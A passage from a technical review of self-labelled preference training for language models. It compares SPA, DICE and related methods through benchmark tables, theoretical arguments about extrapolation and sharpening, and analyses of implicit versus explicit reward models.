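| Supervised model | 7.58 | 4.72 | 901 |
| DPO on the seed pairs | 9.03 | 7.68 | 1,802 |
| SPA, round 1 | 11.88 | 12.95 | 2,150 |
| SPA, round 2 | 16.23 | 19.94 | 2,749 |
| SPA, round 3 | 15.39 | 21.13 | not reported |

The third round used more than half of the fresh prompts, but the length-controlled win rate fell slightly while the raw win rate kept rising. Over the whole loop, the raw rate gained 13.45 points, more than twice the gain in the length-controlled rate. After round 2, responses were already three times as long as the supervised model's, although Kim and colleagues had capped training responses at 300 tokens (about 900 characters) to limit growth in length.

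They also tried subtracting a length penalty from the reward, as DICE does. After two rounds, this shortened the average response to 2,448 characters but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 16.23% to 14.46%. In DICE, however, the penalty produced most of the first-round gain. This may be because DICE picks the best and worst of 16 responses, which magnifies a bias towards length far more than choosing between two does. The scoring reference also differs, and no experiment has separated the two explanations.

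SPA's final model also beat the 11.75% scored by a version of Zephyr that Kim and colleagues trained with ordinary DPO on all of UltraFeedback. That Zephyr model had never trained on its own responses, so the comparison combines the benefit of on-policy data with that of self-labelling, and it doesn't show that the other 58,000 labels were worthless. A Zephyr model trained on the full set of labels reached 20.71% after further training with DICE, which uses both on-policy data and self-labelling.

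The improvement was uneven across subjects. On MT-Bench, SPA gained almost nothing in coding and got worse at mathematics.

### From 6,000 labels down to none

Kim and colleagues repeated the first two rounds with different amounts of seed data. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Share of UltraFeedback labels | Approximate number of pairs | DPO on the seed pairs (%) | After two rounds of SPA (%) | Gain (points) |
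|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 500 | 7.85 | 10.36 | 2.51 |
| 1.7% | 1,000 | 7.68 | 12.36 | 4.68 |
| 3.3% | 2,000 | 9.03 | 16.23 | 7.20 |
| 10% | 6,000 | 11.37 | 18.52 | 7.15 |

The loop helped at every seed set size, but it helped least when labels were scarcest, so the gap between the smallest and largest seed sets grew from 3.5 points to 8.2.

The run with 1,000 pairs is the most surprising because DPO on those pairs left the win rate almost where the supervised model had been, at 7.58%, yet the loop then added nearly five points. The seed run may have taught the model to rank responses better before it could write better ones. Some of the gain may also have had little to do with the labels.

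Kim and colleagues ran SPA with no seed labels, using Mistral's instruction-tuned model as the policy and the base model it came from as the reference, so the score measures what instruction tuning changed. SPA raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.14% to 11.59% and the raw win rate from 6.31% to 9.79%. The gains are small, and instruction tuning had already trained the policy on examples of good answers. The loop can therefore run without preference labels, but this experiment hardly shows that it needs no human guidance.

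With the usual 2,000 seed pairs, Kim and colleagues also tried three other models:

| Model | Length-controlled win rate, seed DPO to SPA (%) | Raw win rate, seed DPO to SPA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters | 7.02 to 9.10 | 5.67 to 9.43 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.17 to 25.03 | 25.39 to 34.84 |
| Phi-3, 14 billion parameters | 27.70 to 28.77 | 22.12 to 24.14 |

Llama 3's raw win rate rose by 9.45 points, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.86, so nearly all of the improvement disappears once the benchmark corrects for length. The two larger models, which their makers had already tuned to follow instructions, each gained about one length-controlled point, too little to distinguish from noise. Phi-2 stopped improving after one round.

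### The choice of reference, and PairRM

In the cleanest test of how much the scoring method matters, Kim and colleagues ran the second round four times from the same round-1 model, without label softening, changing only the labeller. One labeller was PairRM, an explicit reward model that compares two responses. Its developers trained it on about 500,000 preference pairs, including UltraFeedback.

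| Labeller for round 2 | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (model after round 1) | 10.57 | 11.89 |
| Implicit reward, supervised model as reference | 15.08 | 19.56 |
| Implicit reward, previous round's model as reference | 13.73 | 17.66 |
| PairRM | 13.57 | 13.72 |
| Policy's probability alone, no reference | 12.83 | 12.35 |

The original supervised model was the best reference, as Yang and colleagues also found in their multilingual loop. Without a reference, the preferred response is whichever one the policy was more likely to write. Even this rule gained 2.26 points, half as much as the best labeller. A good part of the loop's gain may therefore come from making the policy more confident in its most likely answers.

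Kim and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward beats PairRM because it changes with the policy, while a frozen reward model has to score responses less and less like its training data. The results only partly support this. Both versions of the implicit reward used the current policy, but the version that used the previous round's model as its reference only tied with PairRM. PairRM also produced a much smaller rise in the raw win rate, so length accounts for some of SPA's apparent lead.

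Over three full rounds the gap was wider, at 15.39% for SPA against 11.87% for PairRM, but the PairRM run started from the supervised model and never trained on the seed pairs. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, a paper that shares SPA's lead author, compared the two labellers from the same starting model, which had been trained with DPO on 10,000 seed pairs and had a win rate of 9.93%. After four rounds of 5,000 prompts each, without label softening, SPA reached 14.23% and PairRM 13.13%. Two repeats of SPA scored 12.58% and 12.64%, so the three SPA runs averaged 13.15%, practically level with PairRM. This is still a good result for the implicit reward, since PairRM had been trained on about fifty times as many labels.

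The same paper tested the trained policies' implicit rewards on Anthropic-HHH, a set of paired answers that people had compared for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. SPA's implicit reward agreed with people's choices only 43.67% of the time on average, worse than guessing, and its accuracy on honesty and harmlessness fell over the rounds. The test used the seed-trained model as the reference, so the scores reflect only what the model learned after seed training. Accuracy on honesty and harmlessness also fell in the PairRM loop, so self-labelling alone can't be the cause.

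The 2,000 labels were much less effective when used to train a prompted judge. Kim, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the supervised model on them to generate its choice between two responses as text, then used this judge to label the data for three rounds. The policy reached only 9.28%, though it too had started without the seed DPO run. After two rounds it was at 9.49%, and updating the judge along with the policy raised this to 9.74%. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that small models acting as judges fall to chance accuracy on datasets of subjective preferences.

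### Later experiments with small seeds

Other groups have had mixed results with SPA. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, reran it with 611 and 6,113 UltraFeedback pairs. Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rate was 18.2% with SPA and 17.0% with DPO on the smaller set, and 19.1% and 18.0% on the larger. On Llama 3 8B, SPA beat DPO by 1.3 and 1.5 points. These runs used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and may have limited what the loop could do. With 1,093 pairs of medical preferences, SPA did worse than DPO on a Mistral-based model (6.7% against 8.7%) and better on a Llama-based one (4.3% against 2.6%).

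Lee and colleagues' own method, SSPO, scores a response by its average log-probability per token and uses the labelled pairs to find the threshold that best separates preferred from rejected responses. It then uses this threshold to mark about 20,000 existing answers from UltraChat, a fine-tuning dataset, as good or bad. Training relies mostly on the real labels at first and shifts gradually to the marked answers. With SSPO, Mistral reached 26.7% with 611 pairs and 30.0% with 6,113. SSPO learns from answers that the policy did not write, so this isn't a pure comparison of labelling methods. Still, the results suggest that a developer with a few hundred labels and a stock of existing answers may do better with SSPO than with SPA.

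*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a method similar to SPA's, with 2,000 seed pairs and the same division of prompts. On Mistral, self-labelled DPO without any treatment of doubtful labels scored 19.76%, over four points above SPA's published result. Giving more weight to the pairs that would do the most harm if mislabelled raised the score to 24.44%.

Chu and colleagues then flipped a quarter of the seed labels to test how much label quality matters in a small seed set. Mistral's win rate fell from 26.90% to 19.70%, but Llama 3's rose from 33.33% to 43.74%. They think the noise kept Llama 3 from overfitting to the small seed set. A ten-point gain from wrong labels looks more like large variation between runs, which would also help explain why the reruns of SPA disagree so much.

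The approach also works for images. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which creates pictures by removing noise step by step. Such a model gives no direct probability for a finished picture, so SAIL adds noise to the picture and measures how much better the trained model predicts that noise than the reference model does. The seed set was 50,000 labelled pairs, about 6% of the full dataset. After three rounds the model scored 0.233 on ImageReward, an automatic measure of human preference, up from 0.072 after the seed run. DPO on the full dataset scored 0.206, though it scored slightly higher than SAIL on another measure, PickScore. The seed pairs remained useful after the first run. Without them in the training mixture, the second round's PickScore fell below the first's.

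Several methods keep using real labels for longer than SPA does. *ABC-Align* (2026) points out that treating machine labels as equal to a few real ones biases training unless the machine labels are perfect. *CoAct* (2026) uses the model's own labels where its judgements are consistent and spends a limited human annotation budget on other examples. *PerSPL* (2026) trains an explicit reward model. In every round, it returns to the labelled comparisons and restarts the reward model from random weights, so that the reward model does not carry over what it learned from the previous round's machine labels.

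## Why can a model gain from labels it made itself?

In a self-labelled round, nobody states a preference. The labels are computed from the policy, its reference model and the sampled responses, so they add no information about what people want beyond what the two models already contain. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no computation on a dataset can add information about what the data describe. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) applies this theorem to preference training. Passing preference pairs through a reward model can only lose information, and sampling from the policy creates none.

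This argument applies only partly to DICE, because its length penalty comes from outside the model. A person chose the rule that preferred responses should not be longer on average than rejected ones. Without that rule, Zephyr gained very little from one round. But SPA improved its model without a length penalty, so the penalty can't be the full explanation.

The inequality limits what a model can learn about preferences, but the model's responses may not yet make full use of what it has already learned.

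### When theory predicts no gain

Swamy and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised case in which the explicit reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, and both training procedures find the exact optimum. In that case, fitting the reward model to the preference pairs and then running reinforcement learning against it gives the same policy as DPO on those pairs, so the extra sampling does not improve the policy.

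Their experiments contradicted the prediction. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, and trained an explicit reward model from the same supervised checkpoint on the same preference pairs. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt, paired the one the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest, and ran DPO on these pairs. This online version beat offline DPO after the same number of training steps, with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, with no new human data.

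Swamy and colleagues think a model can gain from its own labels because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The reward model learns a fairly simple rule, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rules. To test this, they removed the difference in difficulty in two ways. The online round gained about one point at most when the task was to write two-word summaries, and nothing when the reward was word overlap with a stored summary.

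This explanation does not apply well to the implicit reward, which is built from the policy's own token probabilities. Learning that reward is as hard as learning the policy, as Swamy and colleagues point out about DPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the advantage of iterative DPO to its explicit preference model, which a self-labelling loop lacks. Yet Swamy and colleagues also found that using a DPO implicit reward to choose among a DPO policy's samples raised the win rate, although an explicit reward model raised it more.

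### An exact round extrapolates the previous training

The theorem compares methods that use the same reference model and KL penalty. A self-labelled round instead uses the current policy as its new reference, which changes the optimum. The derivation below is not from a published paper, but it needs only the equations behind DPO.

As before, π₋₁ is the supervised model and π₀ the model after DPO on the seed data. Let d be the change that the seed run made to a response's log-probability:

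d = log(π₀(y | x) / π₋₁(y | x))

The first round's implicit reward is then r = βd. Suppose that labels are random draws from the Bradley-Terry formula, so that response 1 wins with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). Suppose also that there are unlimited pairs covering everything the policy can write, and that DPO minimises its loss exactly. The new policy's implicit reward must then equal r, apart from a shift that depends only on the prompt. This gives

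π₁ ∝ π₀ × exp(r / β) = π₀ × exp(d)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The two βs cancel when the scoring and the new DPO run use the same value. Since π₀ is itself π₋₁ × exp(d), the result is

π₁ ∝ π₋₁ × exp(2d)

The round has doubled the seed run's change. If the seed run had also solved its problem exactly, π₁ would be the policy the seed run would have produced with half the KL penalty.

The effect of the second round depends on the reference model used for scoring. DICE uses the previous model, so the reward is β log(π₁ / π₀), which is βd again, and the total push rises from 2 to 3. SPA uses the original model, so the reward is β log(π₁ / π₋₁), or 2βd, and the total rises from 2 to 4. A third round would bring the totals to 4 and 8. If β was 0.1 in the seed run, these totals correspond to seed runs with β at 0.025 and 0.0125.

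The worked example in the first section shows the effect. Its two responses had log-probabilities of −45 and −39 under the supervised model and −42 and −38 after DPO, so d is 3 for response 1 and 1 for response 2.

| Total push | Stage | More probable response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Supervised model | Response 2, by a factor of about 400 |
| 1 | After the seed DPO run | Response 2, by a factor of about 55 |
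| 2 | After round 1 | Response 2, by a factor of about 7 |
| 3 | After round 2, previous model as reference | Equally probable |
| 4 | After round 2, original model as reference | Response 1, by a factor of about 7 |

The implicit reward ranked response 1 higher from the start, but the policy generated it more often only after several more updates, none of which added new information.

In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove that policies trained on the same reward with different KL penalties all have the form π₋₁ × exp(λd). The trained policy has λ = 1, and a larger λ corresponds to a smaller penalty, β / λ. The researchers can approximate any of these policies without training it, by combining the two models' logits at each token.

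Their experiments suggest that a further push helps when the original penalty was too strong. They trained a summarisation model with β at 0.1 and tried values of λ from 0.5 to 10. Another language model, acting as judge, rated some values above 1 better than the trained policy, and retraining with the weaker penalties gave the same result, so the original penalty had been too strong. In another case, the method correctly indicated that the penalty should be stronger. Too large a push damages the text. Zephyr-7B, one of DICE's two starting models, began to lose coherence at λ = 10. A model that rewrote lists of arguments as prose had already begun copying them word for word at λ = 5, with stray characters in between.

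Extrapolation should therefore help when the seed run stopped too early, but it also amplifies whatever that run got wrong. DICE's third round lowered both models' win rates, which is consistent with extrapolating too far. Chen and colleagues instead suspect that the cause was reusing the same prompts in every round. But SPA used fresh prompts each round, and its third round brought no gain either.

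If extrapolation were the whole explanation, combining logits would give the same improvement as DICE without any training. Chen and colleagues did not make that comparison. Summarisation experiments by Swamy and colleagues suggest that extrapolation is not the whole explanation, at least with an explicit reward model. One of their online runs started from the supervised model and kept it as the reference, so it had no seed run to extrapolate, but it still beat offline DPO.

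### Hard labels and the choice of reference

DICE and SPA always prefer the response with the higher score rather than drawing labels at random. The label therefore depends only on the ranking, which is the same under 2βd as under βd. After an exact first round, the second round would receive the same labels with either reference. Yet Kim and colleagues, in their work on SPA, and Yang and colleagues both measured better results with the original model as the reference.

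That difference must come from imperfect training. A real first round does not reproduce d exactly, and its errors, such as drift towards longer responses, affect the score less when it also includes the change from the seed run.

Hard labels also leave the loss without a finite optimum. Take the pair in the worked example, whose margin is 0.20. If labels were drawn at random and response 1 won 55% of the time, the average loss would be lowest when the new policy's margin was also 0.20. With hard labels, response 1 always wins, and the loss is 0.60 at a margin of 0.20, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. It keeps falling as the margin grows. In the limit, training would put all the probability on the response with the highest implicit reward.

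The size of the push therefore depends on the training schedule, mainly the number of steps and the learning rate. The sequences 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4 are idealized, and real runs may fall short of them or exceed them. SPA's softened labels restore a finite optimum, at a margin of about 2.2, but only for the 10% of pairs with the lowest confidence.

### Bad responses that the seed pairs miss

Chen and colleagues suspect that much of DICE's gain comes from training on responses close to what the policy currently writes. Their appendix explains why this could matter. For one pair, the DPO loss can be written as

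loss = −log( π(y_w)^β / (π(y_w)^β + R^β π(y_l)^β) )

where R is the reference model's probability for the preferred response divided by its probability for the rejected one. The loss falls to zero if π(y_l) does. Nothing in it requires other bad responses to become less likely.

Suppose the policy writes some bad response 90% of the time, and that response never appears in the dataset. Training that doesn't lower that probability cannot raise the best response above 10%. With a fixed dataset, the problem can persist through every round. On-policy sampling tends to find such responses because the policy writes them often. A response that the policy writes 20% of the time has a 97% chance of appearing among DICE's 16 samples.

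The argument is less convincing for long responses, because a policy rarely generates the same one twice. For these, it holds only if training against one bad response also makes similar ones less likely. It also assumes that the labeller ranks the bad response correctly. Chen and colleagues define the best response by people's true preferences, whereas DICE ranks responses by an implicit reward learned from seed pairs that contained nothing like the bad response.

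Under the extrapolation formula, the next round makes such a response less common if the seed run left its probability unchanged while raising that of better ones. If the seed run raised its probability by accident, its implicit reward is high and the next round makes it more common. On-policy sampling brings the response into the training data, but whether this helps depends on its implicit reward.

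*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) provides some direct evidence that sampling matters. It tested several explanations for the advantage of online training, and its data experiments pointed to on-policy generation as the key factor. Swamy and colleagues are less sure, because a model trained on the old responses labels the new ones. When they added prompts and nearly tripled the on-policy data, the win rate barely changed. This is evidence that more on-policy pairs don't always help, though a smaller set may already have covered the common mistakes.

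### Sharpening

Another theory explains the gain in terms of computation. A language model can easily calculate the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so there is almost certainly no efficient general method. A model may therefore assign a high score to a good response that it rarely produces. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses the term sharpening for any process that moves a model towards the responses it scores highly. The training does the work of a long search in advance, so the model doesn't have to search when it answers.

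Their definition allows any score computed from the model, but their theorems use the plain log-probability, log π(y | x). Let y* be the original model's most probable response to a prompt. Training succeeds if the new model gives y* a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. The difficulty depends on how often the original model writes y* already, which they measure with a coverage coefficient:

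C = average over prompts of 1 / π(y* | x)

If y* has a probability of one in a thousand on every prompt, C is 1,000. In the worst case, any method that can only sample responses and evaluate their probabilities needs on the order of C × log|Π| / ε² samples, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, where |Π| is the number of models that training could produce. Supervised fine-tuning on the most probable of many samples comes close to this minimum.

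Huang and colleagues also analyse a variant of DPO, which needs on the order of

C_conc / (γ² δ² ε²)

samples, again ignoring logarithms. C_conc is a stricter version of the coverage coefficient that applies to every model training could produce. The margin γ is the relative gap between the probabilities of the best response and the runner-up, so near-ties make the problem much harder. The proof assumes that the set of possible models includes the exact solution. The variant also trains on the size of the difference between two scores, which gives it a finite optimum that ordinary DPO with hard labels lacks.

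In experiments, they drew 50 responses and kept the most probable one. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, and it often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. They then fine-tuned models on the selected responses. On MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 19% relative to greedy decoding for Phi-3.5-Mini and by 9% for Mistral 7B, though the uncertainty for Mistral was nearly 6 points. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are somewhat inflated.

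Later work further supports the computational reading. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a procedure by Karan and Du that samples from a sharpened version of a model without training it. The procedure's reasoning accuracy is competitive with that of models trained by strong reinforcement learning methods.

None of Huang and colleagues' guarantees applies directly to DICE or SPA, because a log-ratio can rank responses differently from a log-probability. An exact round with log π as the reward turns π into a policy proportional to π^(1 + 1/β), whereas one with the implicit reward turns π₀ into a policy proportional to π₀² / π₋₁. The two scores would be certain to rank responses identically if the reference model gave every response the same probability, but real reference models do not. In the worked example, the log-probability is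 higher for response 2 and the implicit reward is higher for response 1.

Huang and colleagues found that choosing responses by log-probability could favour short answers that skipped useful reasoning, whereas the implicit reward tends to favour long ones. The implicit reward may also be harder to sharpen because it is a log-ratio, and the response whose probability DPO raised most can be one the policy almost never writes. The closest test of plain sharpening in this setting is SPA's labeller with no reference model, whose labels produced half the gain of the best labeller's.

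The choice of responses matters, since training on unselected samples does not sharpen a model by itself. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) finds that plain self-training, in which a model imitates its own samples, is neutral in expectation. The sharpening seen in practice came mostly from training on the same answers more than once, and the rest from sampling that cut off unlikely tokens. With one pass and exact sampling, the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are, stayed flat. Similarly, if coin flips decided the labels in DPO, the average loss would be lowest if the policy stayed unchanged. Gains from a self-labelled round must therefore depend on how the score ranks the responses.

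### Theory for repeated rounds

Huang and colleagues analyse a single round. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the theory to many rounds. In each round, the current policy is the reference and its log-probability is the reward. They measure the starting model by κ₀, the same quantity as Huang and colleagues' C. A large κ₀ means the model spreads its probability thinly over many responses.

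With n pairs, there are hard cases in which any single-round method leaves the model unsure on at least about √(κ₀ log|Π| / n) of prompts, where unsure means giving its own top response a probability of 1/2 or less. Repeated rounds reduce the influence of a poor start. After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the model gives its top response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most on the order of

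(1 / (γδ√n)) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2) ]

The constant c is the lowest probability the model gives its top response on any prompt in any round, and γ is now the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. Only the second term in the brackets contains κ₀, and it shrinks exponentially as T grows. Fu and colleagues think this decay is why self-rewarding works, and they note that it matches the large early gains and later plateau in experiments.

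The theorem, though, guarantees the final model's confidence in its own top response, not the quality of that response. A model that became certain of its mistakes would still satisfy the bound. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds do not aim to fit outside preferences.

The assumptions are also demanding for long text. If a model gives its top token a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003, so 1/√c is about 194. With 10,000 pairs, γ = 1 and δ = 1/2, the first term of the bound alone is about 3.9, before any logarithmic factors. The bound limits a share of prompts, so it is useless above 1. The result is more informative for short answers or for models that are already confident.

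In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that methods such as debate between copies of a model work by finding behaviour that is consistent across many prompts, so that each answer helps to predict the others. This account does not rely on confidence in single responses. They prove that, among a broad class of methods, favouring coherence across prompts under a pretrained model optimises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. DICE and SPA compare responses only within a prompt, so this theory gives them little direct support. A loop that also checked its labels for consistency across prompts would be closer to what Qiu and colleagues describe.

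## Does the implicit reward label new responses better than a separate reward model?

The gain from a self-labelled round depends on how well the implicit reward ranks new responses. An alternative is to train an explicit reward model on the same seed pairs and use its rankings. The explicit model does better in most experiments that compare the two on equal terms. The main exception is a test of DICE's labels, but Chen and colleagues ran it on pairs they had selected with the implicit reward, which gave the implicit reward an advantage.

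### The test of DICE's labels

Chen and colleagues took 500 response pairs from the first round of DICE on Zephyr and asked GPT-4o which response in each pair was better. They then counted how often Zephyr's implicit reward and two explicit reward models agreed with GPT-4o. They trained one of the reward models themselves, from the same supervised model and on the same UltraFeedback pairs as Zephyr. The other was a ready-made model that the maintainers of OpenRLHF, a training toolkit, had trained on far more data.

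| Labeller | Training pairs | Agreement with GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 60,000 | 69.8 |
| Explicit reward model, same data | 60,000 | 62.4 |
| Explicit reward model, OpenRLHF | 555,000 | 65.6 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward has an advantage on the policy's own responses, but that explicit reward models do better over a wider range of tasks when preference data is abundant. With 500 pairs, each percentage has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. The implicit reward's 7.4-point lead over the reward model trained on the same data is probably more than chance, but its 4.2-point lead over the OpenRLHF model could easily be noise.

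The choice of pairs is a bigger problem. DICE paired the responses that the implicit reward ranked best and worst out of 16, so the implicit reward separated them by a wide margin, but the explicit models probably scored some of those pairs almost equally.

A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how much this selection can matter. It assumes that all scores are normally distributed, that two labellers make independent errors, and that each agrees with GPT-4o on about 56.5% of randomly chosen pairs. If each pair instead consists of the best and worst of 16 responses according to the first labeller, that labeller agrees with GPT-4o about 70% of the time and the second about 57%, although they are equally good. Two labellers trained on the same data would share some errors, which would narrow this 13-point gap. But the observed gap was only 7.4 points, so selection alone could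 account for it.

In the test, DICE's first-round labels for Zephyr matched GPT-4o's judgement about 70% of the time. This doesn't show that an explicit reward model would have chosen worse pairs from the same 16 responses, because the labellers didn't each make their own selection.

### A comparison with a known reward

Zhang and colleagues ran such a test. They trained a "gold" reward model based on Mistral 7B and treated its scores as the truth. The prompts, about 4,700 of them in the training set, came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with human preference labels. They relabelled the response pairs with the gold model according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so the response with the lower gold reward was still labelled as preferred about 30% of the time.

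Both labellers started from the same supervised Pythia model, with 1.4 or 2.8 billion parameters, and were trained on the same pairs. They were meant to differ only in how they computed their scores.

Zhang and colleagues then sampled between 2 and 16 responses to each test prompt and used each labeller to pick the best and the worst. The explicit model was more accurate for every number of responses. Its preference probabilities were also closer to the true ones on validation pairs. When they trained new policies to match each labeller's probabilities, the policy trained on the explicit model's probabilities had the higher win rate and gold reward.

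This is better evidence than the DICE test about which labeller picks better pairs, but the set-up may have favoured the explicit model in other ways. The gold reward model, which supplied the "true" preferences, was itself an explicit reward model. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a prompted language model to test whether the explicit model needs this advantage. The explicit model still reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 68.3% for a judge fine-tuned on the task and 52.2% for one that was only prompted. They did not test the implicit reward in this setting.

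The training settings are also unclear. The main text says both labellers used the same learning rate and batch size, but the appendix lists a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for the explicit model and 10⁻⁶ for the policies, with one epoch for each. If the appendix describes this comparison, the implicit reward may have been undertrained. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* reports a search over such settings on Gemma 7B. The implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs was lowest, at 78.1%, after one epoch at 10⁻⁶, and a rate five times higher raised it to 80.0%. An effect of that size could explain part of a gap between the labellers, but probably not a large gap.

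### Whole loops that differ only in the labeller

Accuracy on a set of pairs is an indirect measure of a labeller, because what matters is the policy it produces. Two experiments have run complete loops with each labeller and kept the rest of the recipe the same. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues scored the policies with their gold reward model and averaged the win rates against the supervised model's responses and against the dataset's preferred responses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, seed labels from UltraFeedback and new prompts for the loop, and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

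| Policy | Rounds | DPO on the seed pairs only (%) | Loop with implicit reward (%) | Loop with explicit reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 2 | 10.09 | 11.13 | 13.86 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 3 | 63.26 | 66.76 | 72.69 |

The explicit reward model was ahead after every round in both comparisons. The implicit reward still beat ordinary DPO, though its one-point gain on Gemma is within the benchmark's noise. Its gain over DPO was a little over a quarter of the explicit reward model's on Gemma and a little over a third on Pythia.

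Neither experiment tests DICE. Both policies were small, and neither paper mentions a length penalty, though DICE barely improved Zephyr without one. In the Gemma experiment, the implicit reward was also fixed before the loop began, so its labels could not change with the policy as they do in DICE and SPA.

On larger models, an external reward model did slightly better than the implicit reward in Zhou and colleagues' loop, and SPA did as well as PairRM. But those external models had learned from other preference data, so the comparisons don't separate the effect of the type of labeller from the effect of how much it had learned. Chen and colleagues trained an explicit reward model on DICE's seed data but did not run the loop with it. The most useful missing experiment is therefore to run DICE on a model with at least 7 billion parameters, comparing the implicit reward with that explicit reward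 model as labellers and applying a length penalty to both.

### Memorising the seed labels

Zhang and colleagues think the explicit model does better because it has less freedom to fit the seed labels. The final layer of an explicit reward model based on Pythia 1.4B has about 2,000 parameters and gives the whole response one score. The implicit reward uses the language model's output layer, which has about 103 million parameters and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position. Because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, DPO can fit a label by changing the probabilities of a few tokens.

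They tested this by replacing every training label with a coin flip. Random labels can't help a model predict new pairs, so it can lower its training loss only by memorising them. After three epochs, the explicit model's training loss was still close to 0.69, the value for guessing, while the implicit reward's was close to zero. On validation pairs with the original labels, the explicit model's loss stayed near 0.69, while the implicit reward's rose well above its starting point.

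The implicit reward memorised the random labels faster under these settings, but the explicit model might also have fit them with more epochs or a higher learning rate. Both versions also trained the 1.4-billion-parameter network beneath the final layer, which should have enough capacity to memorise the labels.

Zhang and colleagues support their account with a theorem about how fast a preference model approaches the truth. Let F be a finite set of candidate preference models that includes the true one, and let n be the number of labelled pairs. Choose the candidate that makes the recorded labels most probable. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

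average squared error ≤ 2 log(|F| / δ) / n

where |F| is the number of candidates and the error is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If log |F| is twice as large, the same guarantee requires about twice as many pairs. Since the implicit form can represent more preference functions, its guarantee is weaker.

Both labellers may do much better than their bounds, so a weaker guarantee does not prove a larger error. Real networks also have a continuous range of parameters, so |F| cannot be counted. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the result as a guide to how error scales, and only for labellers of the same size. The theorem also does not directly cover self-labelling, because it averages the error over responses from the distribution that supplied the training pairs, whereas a self-labelled round scores responses from a policy that has since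 changed.

### Depending on the exact words

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer a more specific explanation, arguing that the implicit reward depends too much on which words a response uses. Before a language model predicts the next token, it converts the text so far into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that captures much of the meaning. An explicit reward model computes its score directly from the representation of the whole response, while the implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens.

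To see what follows from this, consider one training step on a preferred response and a rejected one, with the hidden representations held fixed. For an explicit model, the reward of some other response changes in proportion to

h · (h_w − h_l)

where h is the representation of that other response and h_w and h_l are those of the preferred and rejected responses. A paraphrase of the preferred response usually has a similar representation, so its reward rises too.

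For the implicit reward, the change is a sum of comparisons between tokens in the new response and tokens in the training responses. Each comparison has a coefficient:

ρ = (1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0) − a − b + c

Here a is the probability of the new token in the training context, b is the probability of the training token in the new context, and c measures how similar the model's token predictions are in the two contexts.

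Suppose the model gives "Yes" and "Sure" a 50% probability each in both contexts, so a, b and c all equal 0.5. Comparing "Yes" with "Yes" then gives ρ = 0.5, while comparing "Sure" with "Yes" gives ρ = −0.5. Training the model to prefer "Yes" therefore lowers the reward of "Sure", although the two words mean the same thing. This happens because probabilities must sum to 1, so a word can gain probability only if others lose it, and close synonyms are often the most likely alternatives.

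For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward learns nothing at all about words missing from the training pairs. The difference between two log-probabilities after the same prompt is

log π(a | x) − log π(b | x) = (U_a − U_b) · h

where U_a and U_b are the output layer's weights for tokens a and b. Training on a pair changes only the weights of the two tokens in it. If two other tokens never appear in training, their margin stays at zero, and the implicit reward's accuracy on them stays at 50%. An explicit model trained on the same pairs can still rank unseen tokens correctly if their hidden representations separate good answers from bad ones. The proof requires fixed representations and one-token responses, neither of which holds in DICE.

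A test with longer responses and full training gave the same result. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models stayed at 100% accuracy, but the implicit rewards fell to about 2%, far below chance, because learning to prefer the original wording had reversed their ranking of other wordings.

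That test exaggerates the problem because it used only eight training responses. Razin and colleagues ran a more realistic test by training six models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback or on RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
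| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
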